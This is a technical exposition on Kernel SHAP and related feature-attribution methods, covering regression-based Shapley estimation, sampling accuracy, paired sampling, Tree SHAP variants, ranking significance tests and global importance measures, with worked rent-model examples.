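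Musco and Witter (2024) give another proof in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, where they solve the regression's matrix equation directly. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) instead uses the fact that the Shapley values and the regression coefficients are both linear in v. Every game is a weighted sum of games in which a single coalition is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, so it is enough to check those games.

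### The algorithm and its cost

To explain one prediction, Kernel SHAP takes four steps:

1. Choose the coalitions. With few features, the algorithm can use all 2^M − 2 partial coalitions. With more, it uses a sample.
2. Fill in the removed features from the background data.
3. Average the model's outputs for each coalition to estimate v(S).
4. Solve the weighted regression, with φ₀ fixed at the average prediction for the background rows and the sum of all the φ's fixed at f(x).

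With ten features there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions, of which 1,022 are partial. Evaluating every partial coalition with 100 background rows takes 1,022 × 100 = 102,200 model calls for each explained prediction. The empty coalition adds 100 calls for the average prediction, which can be reused for other cases, and the full coalition adds one for the prediction itself. If a call takes a millisecond and the calls run one after another, one explanation takes about 102 seconds and a thousand take more than 28 hours. Each extra feature roughly doubles the number of calls. With 20 features, one explanation needs about 105 million calls, or roughly 29 hours.

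The regression takes little computation compared with the model calls. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, it takes on the order of m × M² + M³ operations for m coalitions and M features. For ten features and all 1,022 coalitions, that is about 100,000 arithmetic operations, or roughly one for each model call, and a call to a forest or a neural network usually takes far more than one. Fumagalli and colleagues note that the regression can still affect the running time when the model is very small.

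When every coalition is used, the regression needs the same values of v as the Shapley formula, so it saves no computation. As Mayer and Wüthrich observe, both become equally impractical as the number of features grows. The regression is useful when the analyst can evaluate only some of the coalitions. Methods that sample individual marginal contributions use each value of v for at most two features. The regression uses each value to help estimate the contributions of all features, because every coalition provides information about both the features it contains and those it leaves out. Estimates from only some of the coalitions contain sampling error, which depends on how many coalitions are drawn and how they are drawn.

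The software can also draw coalitions with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel, as in the version that Covert and Lee analyse. Coalitions with larger kernel weights then appear more often in the sample, so an unweighted regression is enough.

By default, SHAP evaluates up to 2M + 2,048 coalitions. This covers all the partial coalitions for up to 11 features (there are 2,046 for 11), but only about half of the 4,094 for 12 features. Captum's default is 25 coalitions.

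Even when all the coalitions are used, Lundberg and Lee's theorem guarantees Shapley values only if the regression has no penalty that favours simpler explanations. Since version 0.47, SHAP has by default selected ten features with the Lasso before estimating the contributions. With 11 or more features, an analyst who wants the exact regression has to turn this selection off. Studies with that many features should report the setting, because a zero contribution may come from the selection step rather than the model.

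### LIME's local regression

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had already used a small regression to explain predictions in LIME, which they published in 2016. Like Kernel SHAP, LIME switches parts of an input on and off, records the model's outputs and fits an additive explanation to them. The parts can be words in a text or patches of pixels in an image, where a missing patch is replaced by an average of the neighbouring pixels.

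LIME gives more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original, and it can add a penalty for complexity. Lundberg and Lee describe these choices as heuristic and show that they do not generally produce Shapley values. As a result, LIME's contributions may not add up to the prediction, or a feature's contribution may fall when its effect on the model rises. The Shapley kernel instead gives a coalition with one known feature the same weight as a coalition with one missing feature. The methods are otherwise so similar that Captum implements Kernel SHAP as a version of LIME with a different weighting function and an ordinary linear regression.

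The choice of regression weights can reverse the sign of an estimated contribution. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) explained the same prediction of a ten-feature decision tree with the Shapley kernel and with LIME's exponential kernel, and some of the estimated effects had opposite signs.

A small example from the 2017 paper shows how this happens. A sickness score is 0 with no symptoms, 5 with either a fever or a cough, and 2 with both. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley value of each is 1, because a symptom adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second. If a local regression gives a weight of 1 to the patient's actual symptoms, 1/2 to each case with one symptom removed and 1/4 to the case with neither, each symptom gets a contribution of −1/3. The explanation then gives the patient a score of about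 2.9 instead of the true score of 2.

The negative sign is reasonable because a local regression is meant to describe what happens near this patient, where removing one symptom raises the score from 2 to 5. The Shapley values instead divide up the whole change from no symptoms to both. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to assign credit for the patient's score to the two symptoms, and found that their answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. However, the task was to divide up a score, which is what the Shapley value is designed to do, so the result is weak evidence about which method better describes a model's behaviour near a case.

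### The earlier least-squares result

The connection between Shapley values and least squares is older than LIME. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) traces it to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues, who looked for the additive game closest to a given game, with the total fixed and with positive weights that depend only on coalition size. They solved it in general and obtained the Shapley value as a special case. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge the result in a footnote, saying they discovered the parallel while preparing their manuscript. Their kernel formula had also appeared in their 2016 paper, before they introduced the name Kernel SHAP.

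The weight formula printed in Faigle and Grabisch is inverted. It gives C(M − 2, s − 1), but the correct weight is 1/C(M − 2, s − 1). For four features, the printed formula would give coalitions of two features the most weight instead of the least.

Shapley values had also been used to explain predictions before. An earlier method, Shapley sampling values, averaged marginal contributions over a sample of orders and filled in removed features from the training data. Lundberg and Lee linked the two approaches by showing which weights make a LIME-style regression return Shapley values. They then used that regression to estimate all the feature contributions for a black-box model together. In their tests on two decision trees, this gave more accurate estimates than Shapley sampling values for the same number of model calls, particularly when they added a penalty to the regression.

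Faigle and Grabisch prove that every rule that divides credit linearly in v solves some least-squares problem, so the least-squares form does not by itself make the Shapley value special. For example, with equal weights and no constraints at the empty and full coalitions, the solution is the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contributions equally over all coalitions. The argument for Kernel SHAP's weights therefore depends on the fairness properties of the Shapley value, and the regression is a way to calculate that value.

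### What "model-agnostic" buys and costs

Kernel SHAP is model-agnostic because it needs only a model's predictions. It can explain a random forest, a neural network, a set of hand-written rules or a commercial service that returns only scores. The explained function can also include the data preparation steps, so that the contributions refer to the original columns rather than transformed ones. An analyst can use the same background data and removal rule to explain two very different models, which makes their contributions easier to compare.

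Kernel SHAP's main drawback is the number of model calls it needs. It doesn't use any information about how the model works, so it can detect interactions only by running the model on different combinations of features, and it must start again for each prediction. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) consider this too slow for some uses with large models. They instead train a neural network to output the contributions directly, using the same weighted squared error over many cases. On datasets of news articles, census records and company bankruptcies, Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations to match the network's accuracy. The network needs only one pass for each new prediction, but it must be trained first.

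Ignoring the model's structure is especially wasteful for a random forest, because the trees already show which features interact. Tree SHAP uses that structure to compute contributions without sampling coalitions. Mayer and Wüthrich warn, however, that its results usually differ from Kernel SHAP's, mainly because Tree SHAP takes its averages for removed features from the tree itself, a form of conditional removal, while Kernel SHAP typically uses marginal removal. A study that reports "SHAP values" for a forest therefore needs to name the algorithm as well as the value function.

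## How accurate Kernel SHAP is with limited model calls

When there are too many features to evaluate every coalition, Kernel SHAP fits its regression to a sample of coalitions. The estimated contributions then depend partly on which coalitions the sample includes.

### Leaving out a coalition

To see this effect in the three-feature rent game, suppose the software never evaluates {3}, the coalition in which only the balcony is known. Of the remaining errors, two involve φ₁, two involve φ₂ and one, φ₃ − 3, involves φ₃. The errors are smallest when φ₁ = 7.5, φ₂ = 6 and φ₃ = 3, but these values add up to 16.5 instead of the required 15. Least squares removes the extra 1.5 by taking 0.375 from each of φ₁ and φ₂ and 0.75 from φ₃. It takes twice as much from φ₃ because φ₃ appears in only one error rather than two.

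| Coalitions left out | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| {3} | 7.125 | 5.625 | 2.25 |
| {1,2} | 7.875 | 6.375 | 0.75 |
| {3} and {1,2} | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

The contributions in every row add up to 15 because the regression constrains them to that total for any sample. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the sample was large enough.

Leaving out only {3} makes φ₃ too high by 0.75, and leaving out only its complement, {1,2}, makes φ₃ too low by the same amount. The last row leaves out both, which removes the imbalance, so it is exact even though it uses the fewest evaluations.

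### Bias and variance

A sampling method's estimates may be off on average over many repeated runs (bias) or scatter from run to run (variance). Covert and Lee studied both for a version of Kernel SHAP that draws coalitions independently, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel. They showed that its estimates converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows (consistency), but could not establish whether the estimates are unbiased for a finite sample.

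The difficulty lies in the regression formula, which multiplies the inverse of a random matrix by a random vector. The matrix records how often each pair of features occurs together in the sampled coalitions, and the vector records the average value of the coalitions containing each feature. Covert and Lee built an unbiased alternative that replaces the sampled matrix with its expected value and estimates only the vector. The expected value can be calculated from the kernel alone. For example, a randomly drawn coalition contains any given feature with probability 1/2 and, in a three-feature game, any given pair of features with probability 1/6.

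Correcting Kernel SHAP's bias makes its estimates worse in practice. Over 250 runs on one prediction from a census income dataset, nearly all the error in both estimators came from variance. The original had almost no bias and far less variance than the unbiased version. Averaged over 100 census predictions with 256 sampled coalitions each, the variance was 0.0007 for the original and 0.0208 for the unbiased version.

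An additive game, where v is a sum of separate amounts for each feature, shows why. The original regression fits every sampled coalition perfectly, so it returns the exact contributions once the sample contains enough different coalitions. In the unbiased version, the matrix is fixed but the vector varies with the sample, which adds noise to the contributions. In the original, the matrix and the vector vary together, and much of the noise cancels.

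Mayer and Wüthrich later answered the open question about bias by showing that Kernel SHAP is not strictly unbiased. A random sample can always be too uniform for the regression to have a unique solution, and an estimator that is sometimes undefined cannot be unbiased. This problem rarely matters because it quickly becomes unlikely as the number of draws grows. With three features, it occurs when every draw comes from the same pair of complementary coalitions, which has a probability of 1/27 for four draws and about 1 in 20,000 for ten.

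Mayer and Wüthrich's second, more useful result is a proof that the variance of the original version falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled coalitions. Covert and Lee had proved this for the unbiased version but had only observed it for the original. Mayer and Wüthrich also showed that the original's errors approach a normal distribution with a known covariance. In a four-feature example with 1,000 repetitions at each sample size, the covariance formula accurately predicted the spread of the estimates even with 256 draws. Since the standard deviation falls with the square root of n, halving the typical error takes four times as many coalitions.

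### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Covert and Lee also proposed paired sampling, in which the software evaluates the complement of every coalition it draws. They compared how many samples four estimators needed to reach the same accuracy, using 100 predictions from each of four datasets. The best estimator on each dataset is set to 1:

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
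|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pairing reduced the number of samples that the original estimator needed by a factor of nine on average.

Mayer and Wüthrich partly explained this by showing that, with pairing, Kernel SHAP is exact whenever no interaction involves more than two features, provided the sample contains enough different pairs. The regression fixes the sum of g for a coalition and its complement, so a pair can influence the contributions only through the difference between its two values, v(S) − v(complement). Suppose an amount b appears only when features i and j are both known. It adds b to this difference if S contains both features, subtracts b if S contains neither, and leaves it unchanged if S contains one. The Shapley value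 gives each feature b/2, and adding the shares inside S and subtracting those outside gives the same three results: b, −b and 0. The difference therefore equals the sum of the Shapley values inside S minus the sum of those outside. In the rent game, v(1,2) − v(3) = 12 = 7.5 + 6 − 1.5.

Each pair therefore gives an exact equation for the Shapley values, and the rent game needs only two of these equations. With a three-way interaction, the equations are no longer exact. If knowing all three features adds another 3 units for the flat, the exact contributions are 8.5, 7 and 2.5, but the regression without {3} and {1,2} gives 9, 7.5 and 1.5.

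Fumagalli and colleagues extended the result to games with interactions of any size. They proved that paired Kernel SHAP returns the same estimates as a larger regression that includes a term for every pair of features. With 14 features, that regression has 91 additional coefficients, which paired Kernel SHAP does not need to fit.

The case for pairing is weaker for the unbiased estimator. Covert and Lee wrote that pairing lowers the variance of each contribution in every game, but their proof covers only the vector inside the formula, and computing the contributions from that vector can reverse the effect. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, derived the exact condition. Pairing is certain to help when the product of a coalition's value and its complement's value is positive on average, which is always true if v never changes sign, as with predicted probabilities. When v can be positive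 or negative, as with log-odds, pairing sometimes increased the error in their experiments.

Pairing also works for the older approach of adding features one at a time in random order. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that averaging the contributions from a single order and its reverse gives exact Shapley values if interactions involve at most two features. In the rent game, features 1, 2 and 3 contribute 6, 6 and 3 when added in that order, and 9, 6 and 0 when added in reverse. The averages are 7.5, 6 and 1.5.

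### Knowing when to stop

Kernel SHAP as Lundberg and Lee published it gives no indication of how far its estimates might be from the Shapley values. Under Covert and Lee's stopping rule, the software computes the standard deviation of each contribution and stops when the largest standard deviation is below a chosen fraction t, such as 0.01, of the gap between the highest and lowest contributions.

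Splitting the sample of n coalitions into batches of m gives an estimate of the original estimator's standard deviation. Each batch produces its own set of contributions, and the covariance of these sets, multiplied by m/n, estimates the covariance of the final result from all n coalitions. This requires no extra model runs, because the batches reuse evaluations that the software needs anyway.

The 1/n rule also lets the software forecast how many coalitions it needs. Suppose the contributions in a larger rent model range from −20 to 80 euros, and after 1,000 coalitions the largest standard deviation is 5 euros, or 5% of that 100-euro range. Reducing it to 1% means dividing the standard deviation by five, which takes about 25 times as many coalitions, or 25,000. In Covert and Lee's tests, such forecasts were somewhat too high at first and became more accurate as sampling went on.

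The rule measures only the error from sampling coalitions. It treats the background data as fixed, although different background rows would define a different game. In the earlier example with 100 randomly chosen flats, the choice of background alone gave floor area's contribution a standard error of 30 euros. Reducing the coalition error from 5 euros to 1 euro would hardly improve that explanation if the background is meant to represent the whole city.

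### Newer estimators

Later methods change which coalitions the software draws, or what it fits to their values. Musco and Witter draw coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores, which measure how strongly each row of a regression can affect the fit. In Kernel SHAP's regression, a coalition of s out of M features has a leverage score of 1/C(M, s), so this method makes every coalition size equally likely. With ten features, coalitions of one or nine features make up 22% of the draws, down from 39% under the Shapley kernel, and coalitions of five make up 11%, up from 7%. The regression reweights the sampled coalitions so that it still estimates the Shapley values.

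With leverage sampling, a number of coalitions only slightly more than proportional to the number of features, M, is enough to guarantee with high probability that the sampled regression fits v almost as well as the regression on all coalitions. This guarantee is weaker when features interact strongly, because even the best additive g then fits v badly, and a regression that fits almost as well can still have sizeable errors in the contributions.

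Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, keep the sampling but replace the additive fit. They train a flexible model f to predict v(S) from the coalition S, using a type of model whose Shapley values can be calculated exactly, such as boosted trees. Since Shapley values are additive, the contributions for v are those for f plus those for the remainder v − f. Sampling is then needed only to estimate the contributions for the remainder, which is small if f fits well. To avoid bias, the method corrects each fitted model using coalitions it was not trained on.

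Their comparison covers eight datasets, with 40 evaluations of v per feature. They report the squared error relative to the squared size of the true contributions. Taking the square root of each average gives a typical error in per cent:

| Estimator | Mean relative squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders of features | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Kernel SHAP with leverage sampling | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
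| Regression adjustment with trees | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

Error varies much more between datasets than between methods. Kernel SHAP's relative squared error was 0.0028 for bicycle rentals and 0.00000002 for house prices, a ratio of more than 100,000, so the error measured on one model is a poor guide to the error on another. The tree adjustment needs enough data to train its trees, and with very few evaluations it did worse than Kernel SHAP.

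Fumagalli and colleagues' PolySHAP stays closer to the original. It adds products such as z₁z₂ to the regression, then divides each product's coefficient equally among its features, as the Shapley value splits the joint amounts in the rent game. Paired sampling already accounts for two-way interactions, so PolySHAP improves on paired Kernel SHAP only when it includes products of three or more features.

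Fumagalli and colleagues tested it on 15 models with 8 to 101 features, using up to 20,000 coalitions. Including all three-way products gave the most accurate estimates on five of the tabular datasets, the largest with 30 features. The gains were modest for models with 60 or more features. A model with 101 features has 166,650 possible three-way products, and 20,000 coalitions cannot determine that many coefficients. They also note that tree-based regression adjustment had an advantage in their tests because the tabular models it had to approximate were forests.

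Adalina subtracts the average of the sampled values from v to reduce the variance. Because the same samples supply both the average and the estimate, it has a slight bias, which disappears as the sample grows. Its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of features, and so does the number of evaluations it needs for a given accuracy if v is bounded. But the worst-case bound in Li and colleagues has large constants. For ten features, values of v between −1 and 1, and a total error below 0.1 with 95% probability, it comes to about 770,000 evaluations, although only 1,022 partial coalitions exist. The bound therefore shows how the number of evaluations grows but doesn't help in choosing how many to run. For Shapley values, Li and colleagues found that unbiased Kernel SHAP can be considerably more accurate than Adalina.

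Some new methods estimate something other than the Shapley value. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, weight very small and very large coalitions more heavily than Shapley's formula does. They judge a ranking by how much performance drops when a model is retrained without the top-ranked features. By that measure, the exact Shapley ranking was the best in only one of the four settings where they could compute it. A method can therefore select features well even if it estimates Shapley values poorly.

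### Tree SHAP and its two variants

Measuring Kernel SHAP's error requires the exact Shapley values. Tree SHAP can compute them for a forest, even one with hundreds of features, because each tree's prediction depends on a limited number of tests. Tree SHAP's two variants fill in removed features differently.

The path-dependent variant needs no background data. When a tree splits on a removed feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. The marginal variant, usually called interventional, compares the explained case with one background row at a time. If both would take the same branch at a split, the algorithm follows that branch. If they would take different branches, it follows the explained case's branch when the feature is known and the background row's branch when the feature is removed.

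In the marginal variant, the algorithm reaches a given leaf only if certain features (a of them) are known and certain others (b of them) are removed. The Shapley formula adds (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! times the leaf's prediction to the contribution of each feature that must be known, and subtracts a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! times the prediction from the contribution of each feature that must be removed. Summing over the leaves and averaging over trees and background rows gives exact Shapley values without listing the coalitions.

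A small tree shows how the variants differ. Of 100 flats, 50 are small, and the tree predicts a rent of 700 euros for all of them. It splits the 50 large flats by number of rooms, predicting 1,200 euros for the 40 with at least three rooms and 1,000 euros for the other 10. Only 10 of the small flats have at least three rooms. For a large flat with at least three rooms, the expected predictions are:

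| | Path-dependent | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 930 | 930 | 930 |
| Size known | 1,160 | 1,100 | 1,160 |
| Rooms known | 950 | 950 | 1,100 |
| Both known | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Contribution of size | 240 | 210 | 165 |
| Contribution of rooms | 30 | 60 | 105 |

The path-dependent variant matches conditional removal when the size is known, because the tree splits by size first and the branch weights at the lower test apply only to large flats. When only the number of rooms is known, the variant weights the size branches by their proportions in the whole dataset, which ignores the link between rooms and size. The results therefore depend on the order of the tests. In this tree, the path-dependent contributions are further from the conditional ones than the marginal contributions are.

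Only the marginal variant is a suitable benchmark for standard Kernel SHAP. If both methods use the same background rows and explain the same output, they calculate Shapley values for the same game, so any difference comes from Kernel SHAP's sampling or settings. If the benchmark is path-dependent, part of the difference may remain however many coalitions the software evaluates. In this example, the remaining difference would be 30 euros for each feature. Fumagalli and colleagues used the path-dependent variant as the ground truth for their forests, but they also gave every estimator path-dependent values of v, so their comparison is sound.

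### A comparison on molecular data

In *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, Lamens and Bajorath (2025) compared Kernel SHAP with methods designed for particular kinds of models. For each of ten proteins, they combined between 1,305 and 3,858 compounds known to act on it with an equal number of randomly chosen compounds, which they presumed inactive. They represented each compound as 2,048 zeros and ones recording which small groups of atoms it contains. Random forests, neural networks and two kinds of support vector machine all separated active from inactive compounds almost perfectly.

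For random forests, Lamens and Bajorath compared Kernel SHAP with the marginal variant of Tree SHAP and found a correlation of 0.97 between the contributions over all features. The "only little agreement between alternative model explanations" reported in their abstract arose with the neural networks and support vector machines. Some of that disagreement may not be due to error in Kernel SHAP, because DeepSHAP, the method used for the neural networks, is itself an approximation, and the exact values for the support vector machines are on a logarithmic scale.

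The forest explanations still differed in how unequally they spread credit over the features. Lamens and Bajorath measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all non-zero contributions are equal and approaches 1 when a few dominate. Tree SHAP concentrated the credit more than Kernel SHAP did. The difference was greatest for features that a compound lacked, where Kernel SHAP's Gini coefficients varied widely from compound to compound. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.97, because a few large contributions can dominate a correlation over 2,048 features even when the many small ones differ.

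Lamens and Bajorath attribute the differences between methods to random sampling and incomplete convergence. They do not report how many coalitions Kernel SHAP evaluated, which regularisation it used or how many background rows it had, so their results do not distinguish between the possible causes. Calculations from the default settings give a rough idea of how much each cause could matter.

With 2,048 features there are more than 10⁶¹⁶ coalitions, and SHAP evaluates 6,144 of them by default. That is three per feature, compared with 40 per feature in the accuracy table above. Evaluating every coalition of one or 2,047 features would take two thirds of these evaluations, but those coalitions have only about 12% of the total kernel weight. The regression would have to estimate 2,047 free coefficients from 6,144 values, so its estimates of small contributions would be very noisy. The noise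 would matter less for a forest that relies on a few strong features, because their effects are large compared with the noise.

Regularisation would instead limit credit to a few features, at most 0.5% of the 2,048 with SHAP's default selection of ten. It would also make the Gini coefficient erratic, because Lamens and Bajorath calculated it from non-zero contributions only. If just one missing feature were selected, the coefficient would be 0 however large that feature's contribution. Their results for missing features resemble this pattern, though sampling noise could also produce it.

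The background data matter most for rare features. A group of atoms that occurs in 1% of compounds has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 randomly chosen background rows. If the explained compound lacks it too, removing the feature never changes the input, so its contribution is exactly zero. Tree SHAP with a larger background could give the same feature a small contribution. The two methods would then be estimating Shapley values for different games, so evaluating more coalitions would not remove the difference between their results.

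An analyst can separate these causes on any forest. Giving both methods the same background rows removes the effect of the background, and turning off feature selection removes the effect of regularisation. If the remaining difference comes from sampling, it should halve each time the number of coalitions quadruples.

For the most important features, the choice between Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP made little practical difference in this study. Lamens and Bajorath removed the lowest-ranked features in stages and retrained the models. The forests had similar accuracy whichever method ranked the features, and performance held up until about 2,000 of the 2,048 features were gone. Both methods therefore found features needed for prediction, but this test cannot show whether they ranked those features in the same order.

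### When sampling error changes a ranking

An error in a contribution changes a ranking only if it is large compared with the gap to a neighbouring feature. Leaving out {3} in the rent game changed all three contributions but not their order. Suppose that in a larger model, floor area contributes 75 euros and distance to the centre 60 euros. If the two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 15 euros each, a new run has a 24% chance of reversing their order. Sampling four times as many coalitions halves the standard deviation to 7.5 euros and lowers the chance to 8%. Even with this smaller standard deviation, two features only 3 euros apart would have a 39% chance of being reversed.

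*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides tests for whether a feature's rank would stay the same with further sampling. An ordinary comparison of the top two features is misleading because the top feature ranks first partly because of sampling errors in its favor. The paper's test corrects for this by calculating how likely so large a lead would be if the feature were not really the most important, given that it ranked first. The procedure then moves down the ranking and stops at the first feature whose lead is not significant. With a 5% error rate, the ranks it has confirmed are all correct with at least 95% probability. A separate test checks only whether the right k features are at the top, in any order. Both tests can use the absolute values of contributions.

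Suppose no other feature in the larger rent model contributes more than 15 euros. With a standard deviation of 5 euros, floor area's lead over distance has a p-value of 0.03, so floor area ranks first at the 5% level. With a standard deviation of 7.5 euros, the p-value is 0.16, so the order of the two is uncertain. The test for the top two as a set still succeeds easily, because both are far ahead of the rest. A study could then report the two most important features without ranking them against each other.

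The tests assume that the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed. Kernel SHAP's estimates are slightly correlated because each coalition is used to estimate all of them, but Goldwasser and Hooker found that the tests remained valid and were somewhat conservative. Feature selection is a more serious problem because it biases the estimates, so it is better to turn it off when using the tests. The tests also treat the background data and removal rule as fixed, so a confirmed rank could still change with different background data.

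Sampling until the test succeeds raises the error rate, because every repetition of the test is another chance to succeed by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two procedures that avoid this problem. One uses a sequential test, which stays valid however often the analyst checks the results. The other estimates how many samples it needs to separate the features whose order is in doubt, and draws that many. Both need many samples when contributions are close. Halving the gap between two features roughly quadruples the number of samples, and if two contributions are exactly equal, no amount of sampling can put them in order.

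## Mean absolute contribution as global importance

To turn Kernel SHAP's explanations into a global ranking, analysts usually order the features by mean absolute contribution. For feature i and n predictions, this is

Iᵢ = ( |φᵢ⁽¹⁾| + |φᵢ⁽²⁾| + … + |φᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾| ) / n,

where φᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the feature's contribution to the kth prediction. The result is in the units of the model's output. According to Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, this average and the mean squared contribution are the two most common ways to turn local explanations into a global ranking.

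### Why the average uses absolute values

Suppose a linear rent model uses floor area, distance to the centre and whether there is a private roof terrace. An analyst explains four flats and uses the same four as background data. The contributions, in euros, are:

| Flat | Floor area | Distance | Roof terrace | Predicted rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +80 | −50 | +90 | 1,020 |
| B | −80 | +50 | −30 | 840 |
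| C | +70 | +50 | −30 | 990 |
| D | −70 | −50 | −30 | 750 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Mean absolute | 75 | 50 | 45 | |

The signed contributions cancel for every feature because each one compares a flat with the average flat. This also happens in non-linear models under conditional removal, where the population average of v(S) is the average prediction for every coalition S, so adding a feature does not change that average. The same is true of marginal removal if the features are independent, but if they are dependent, a single feature's signed average can differ from zero.

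Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation, but the sum of the averages no longer has a useful meaning. Here the averages total 170 euros, while the four predictions differ from the mean by an average of 105 euros. Floor area makes up 44% of the total but does not necessarily account for 44% of the differences in predicted rent.

The average also hides the direction and spread of the effects. Distance and the roof terrace have similar averages, although distance changes every rent by 50 euros and the terrace changes one rent by 90 and the others by 30. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained boosted trees on 79 features of 14,407 Americans to predict the risk of death, and calculated the contributions with Tree SHAP. A bar chart of the averages gave one number per feature, while a plot with one dot per person showed that many medical measurements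 hardly affected most people's predicted risk but greatly raised it for a few.

The average also doesn't show whether features interact. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The features act separately in the model (x₁ + x₂)/2, but in the model x₁x₂, knowing one feature doesn't change the expected output unless the other is also known. Both features have a mean absolute contribution of 0.5 in both models, so the two bar charts are identical.

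### Moving a prediction and improving it

Iᵢ measures how far a feature moves the model's output, not whether that movement makes predictions more accurate. Its formula doesn't use actual outcomes, so an analyst can calculate Iᵢ for flats whose real rents are unknown.

Suppose half the flats in a town are large and rent for 950 euros, and the other half are small and rent for 850. A model predicts these rents correctly from size, but adds 50 euros if the street number is odd and subtracts 50 if it is even. Street numbers have nothing to do with rent or size. Size and street number each contribute +50 or −50 to every prediction, so both have a mean absolute contribution of 50 euros. Yet every prediction is wrong by 50 euros because of the street number and would be exact without it.

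A model can acquire such a term by overfitting. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) describes a milder case in a boosted-tree model. Tree SHAP gave a noise feature a larger contribution than it gave one of the informative features for a prediction near the median, but the same noise feature contributed little to a prediction near the 90th percentile.

Sampling errors in Kernel SHAP also inflate the average. If a feature's exact contributions are all zero but the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 euros, its mean absolute contribution will be about 4 euros. Evaluating more coalitions for each prediction reduces this bias, but explaining more predictions does not, because absolute errors cannot cancel. A contribution of 75 euros would hardly be affected, so the bias matters mostly at the bottom of a ranking.

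Whitehouse and colleagues estimate and subtract a related bias, which arises when the aim is to describe the real relationship between the features and the outcome rather than one fitted model. Errors in the fitted model then carry over into the average, and the usual confidence interval is valid only if the model's error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which flexible models cannot achieve. Their method also replaces the absolute value, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth curve that approaches the absolute value as the sample grows. They report that no earlier method gave confidence intervals for the mean absolute or mean squared contribution.

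### SAGE and permutation importance

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, propose a measure that does depend on the outcomes. SAGE ("Shapley additive global importance") applies the Shapley formula to a different game. Its v(S) is the reduction in the model's average error, compared with predicting the mean for every case, when only the features in S are known. In the street-number example, with squared error:

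| Known features | Mean squared error | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2,500 | 0 |
| size | 0 | 2,500 |
| street number | 5,000 | −2,500 |
| both | 2,500 | 0 |

The SAGE values are 2,500 for size and −2,500 for street number. They add up to zero because the complete model is no more accurate than predicting 900 euros for every flat.

Permutation importance gives a third result. Shuffling size among the flats raises the mean squared error from 2,500 to 7,500. Shuffling street numbers leaves it at 2,500, because one irrelevant number replaces another.

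| Measure | Size | Street number |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute contribution (euros) | 50 | 50 |
| SAGE (squared euros) | 2,500 | −2,500 |
| Permutation importance (squared euros) | 5,000 | 0 |

SAGE penalises the street number because removing it averages the predictions over odd and even numbers before the error is calculated, which eliminates the noise. Permutation importance shuffles the street number instead, which keeps the noise in every prediction. It also shuffles one feature while the model has all the others, whereas SAGE averages over feature coalitions of every size.

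A SAGE value is also the average of a feature's Shapley contributions to the error on individual cases. These contributions keep their signs, so cases in which the feature makes the prediction worse count against it. Lundberg and colleagues used such contributions to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap did not noticeably change the model's overall error, but it clearly changed the error contribution of one of the room features.

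Calculating SAGE from individual explanations takes a lot of computation. Covert and colleagues instead sample cases and coalitions together, which took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations in their tests. Covert and Lee later adapted Kernel SHAP's regression to estimate SAGE values.

If the model's own predictions replace the outcomes, SAGE with squared error divides up the variance of the model's output instead of its accuracy. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's share is exactly its mean squared contribution. Mean squared and mean absolute contributions are therefore closer to measures of a function's sensitivity to its inputs than of predictive value.

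Covert and colleagues tested SAGE by retraining models on thousands of random feature subsets from five datasets and correlating each subset's total feature importance with the retrained model's performance. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets and was close to the highest on the other two, though permutation importance was often almost as good. The test did not include mean absolute contributions, so it does not show whether they would have done worse, or by how much.

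The measures can differ greatly on real models. Wang, Mao and colleagues, in *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*, used boosted trees to predict which of 1,470 employees would leave a company, based on 52 features. The ten features with the highest mean absolute contributions under marginal Tree SHAP included four of the top ten by permutation importance, and the ten highest under path-dependent Tree SHAP included three. The two Tree SHAP lists shared only two features, about as many as two random lists of ten would.

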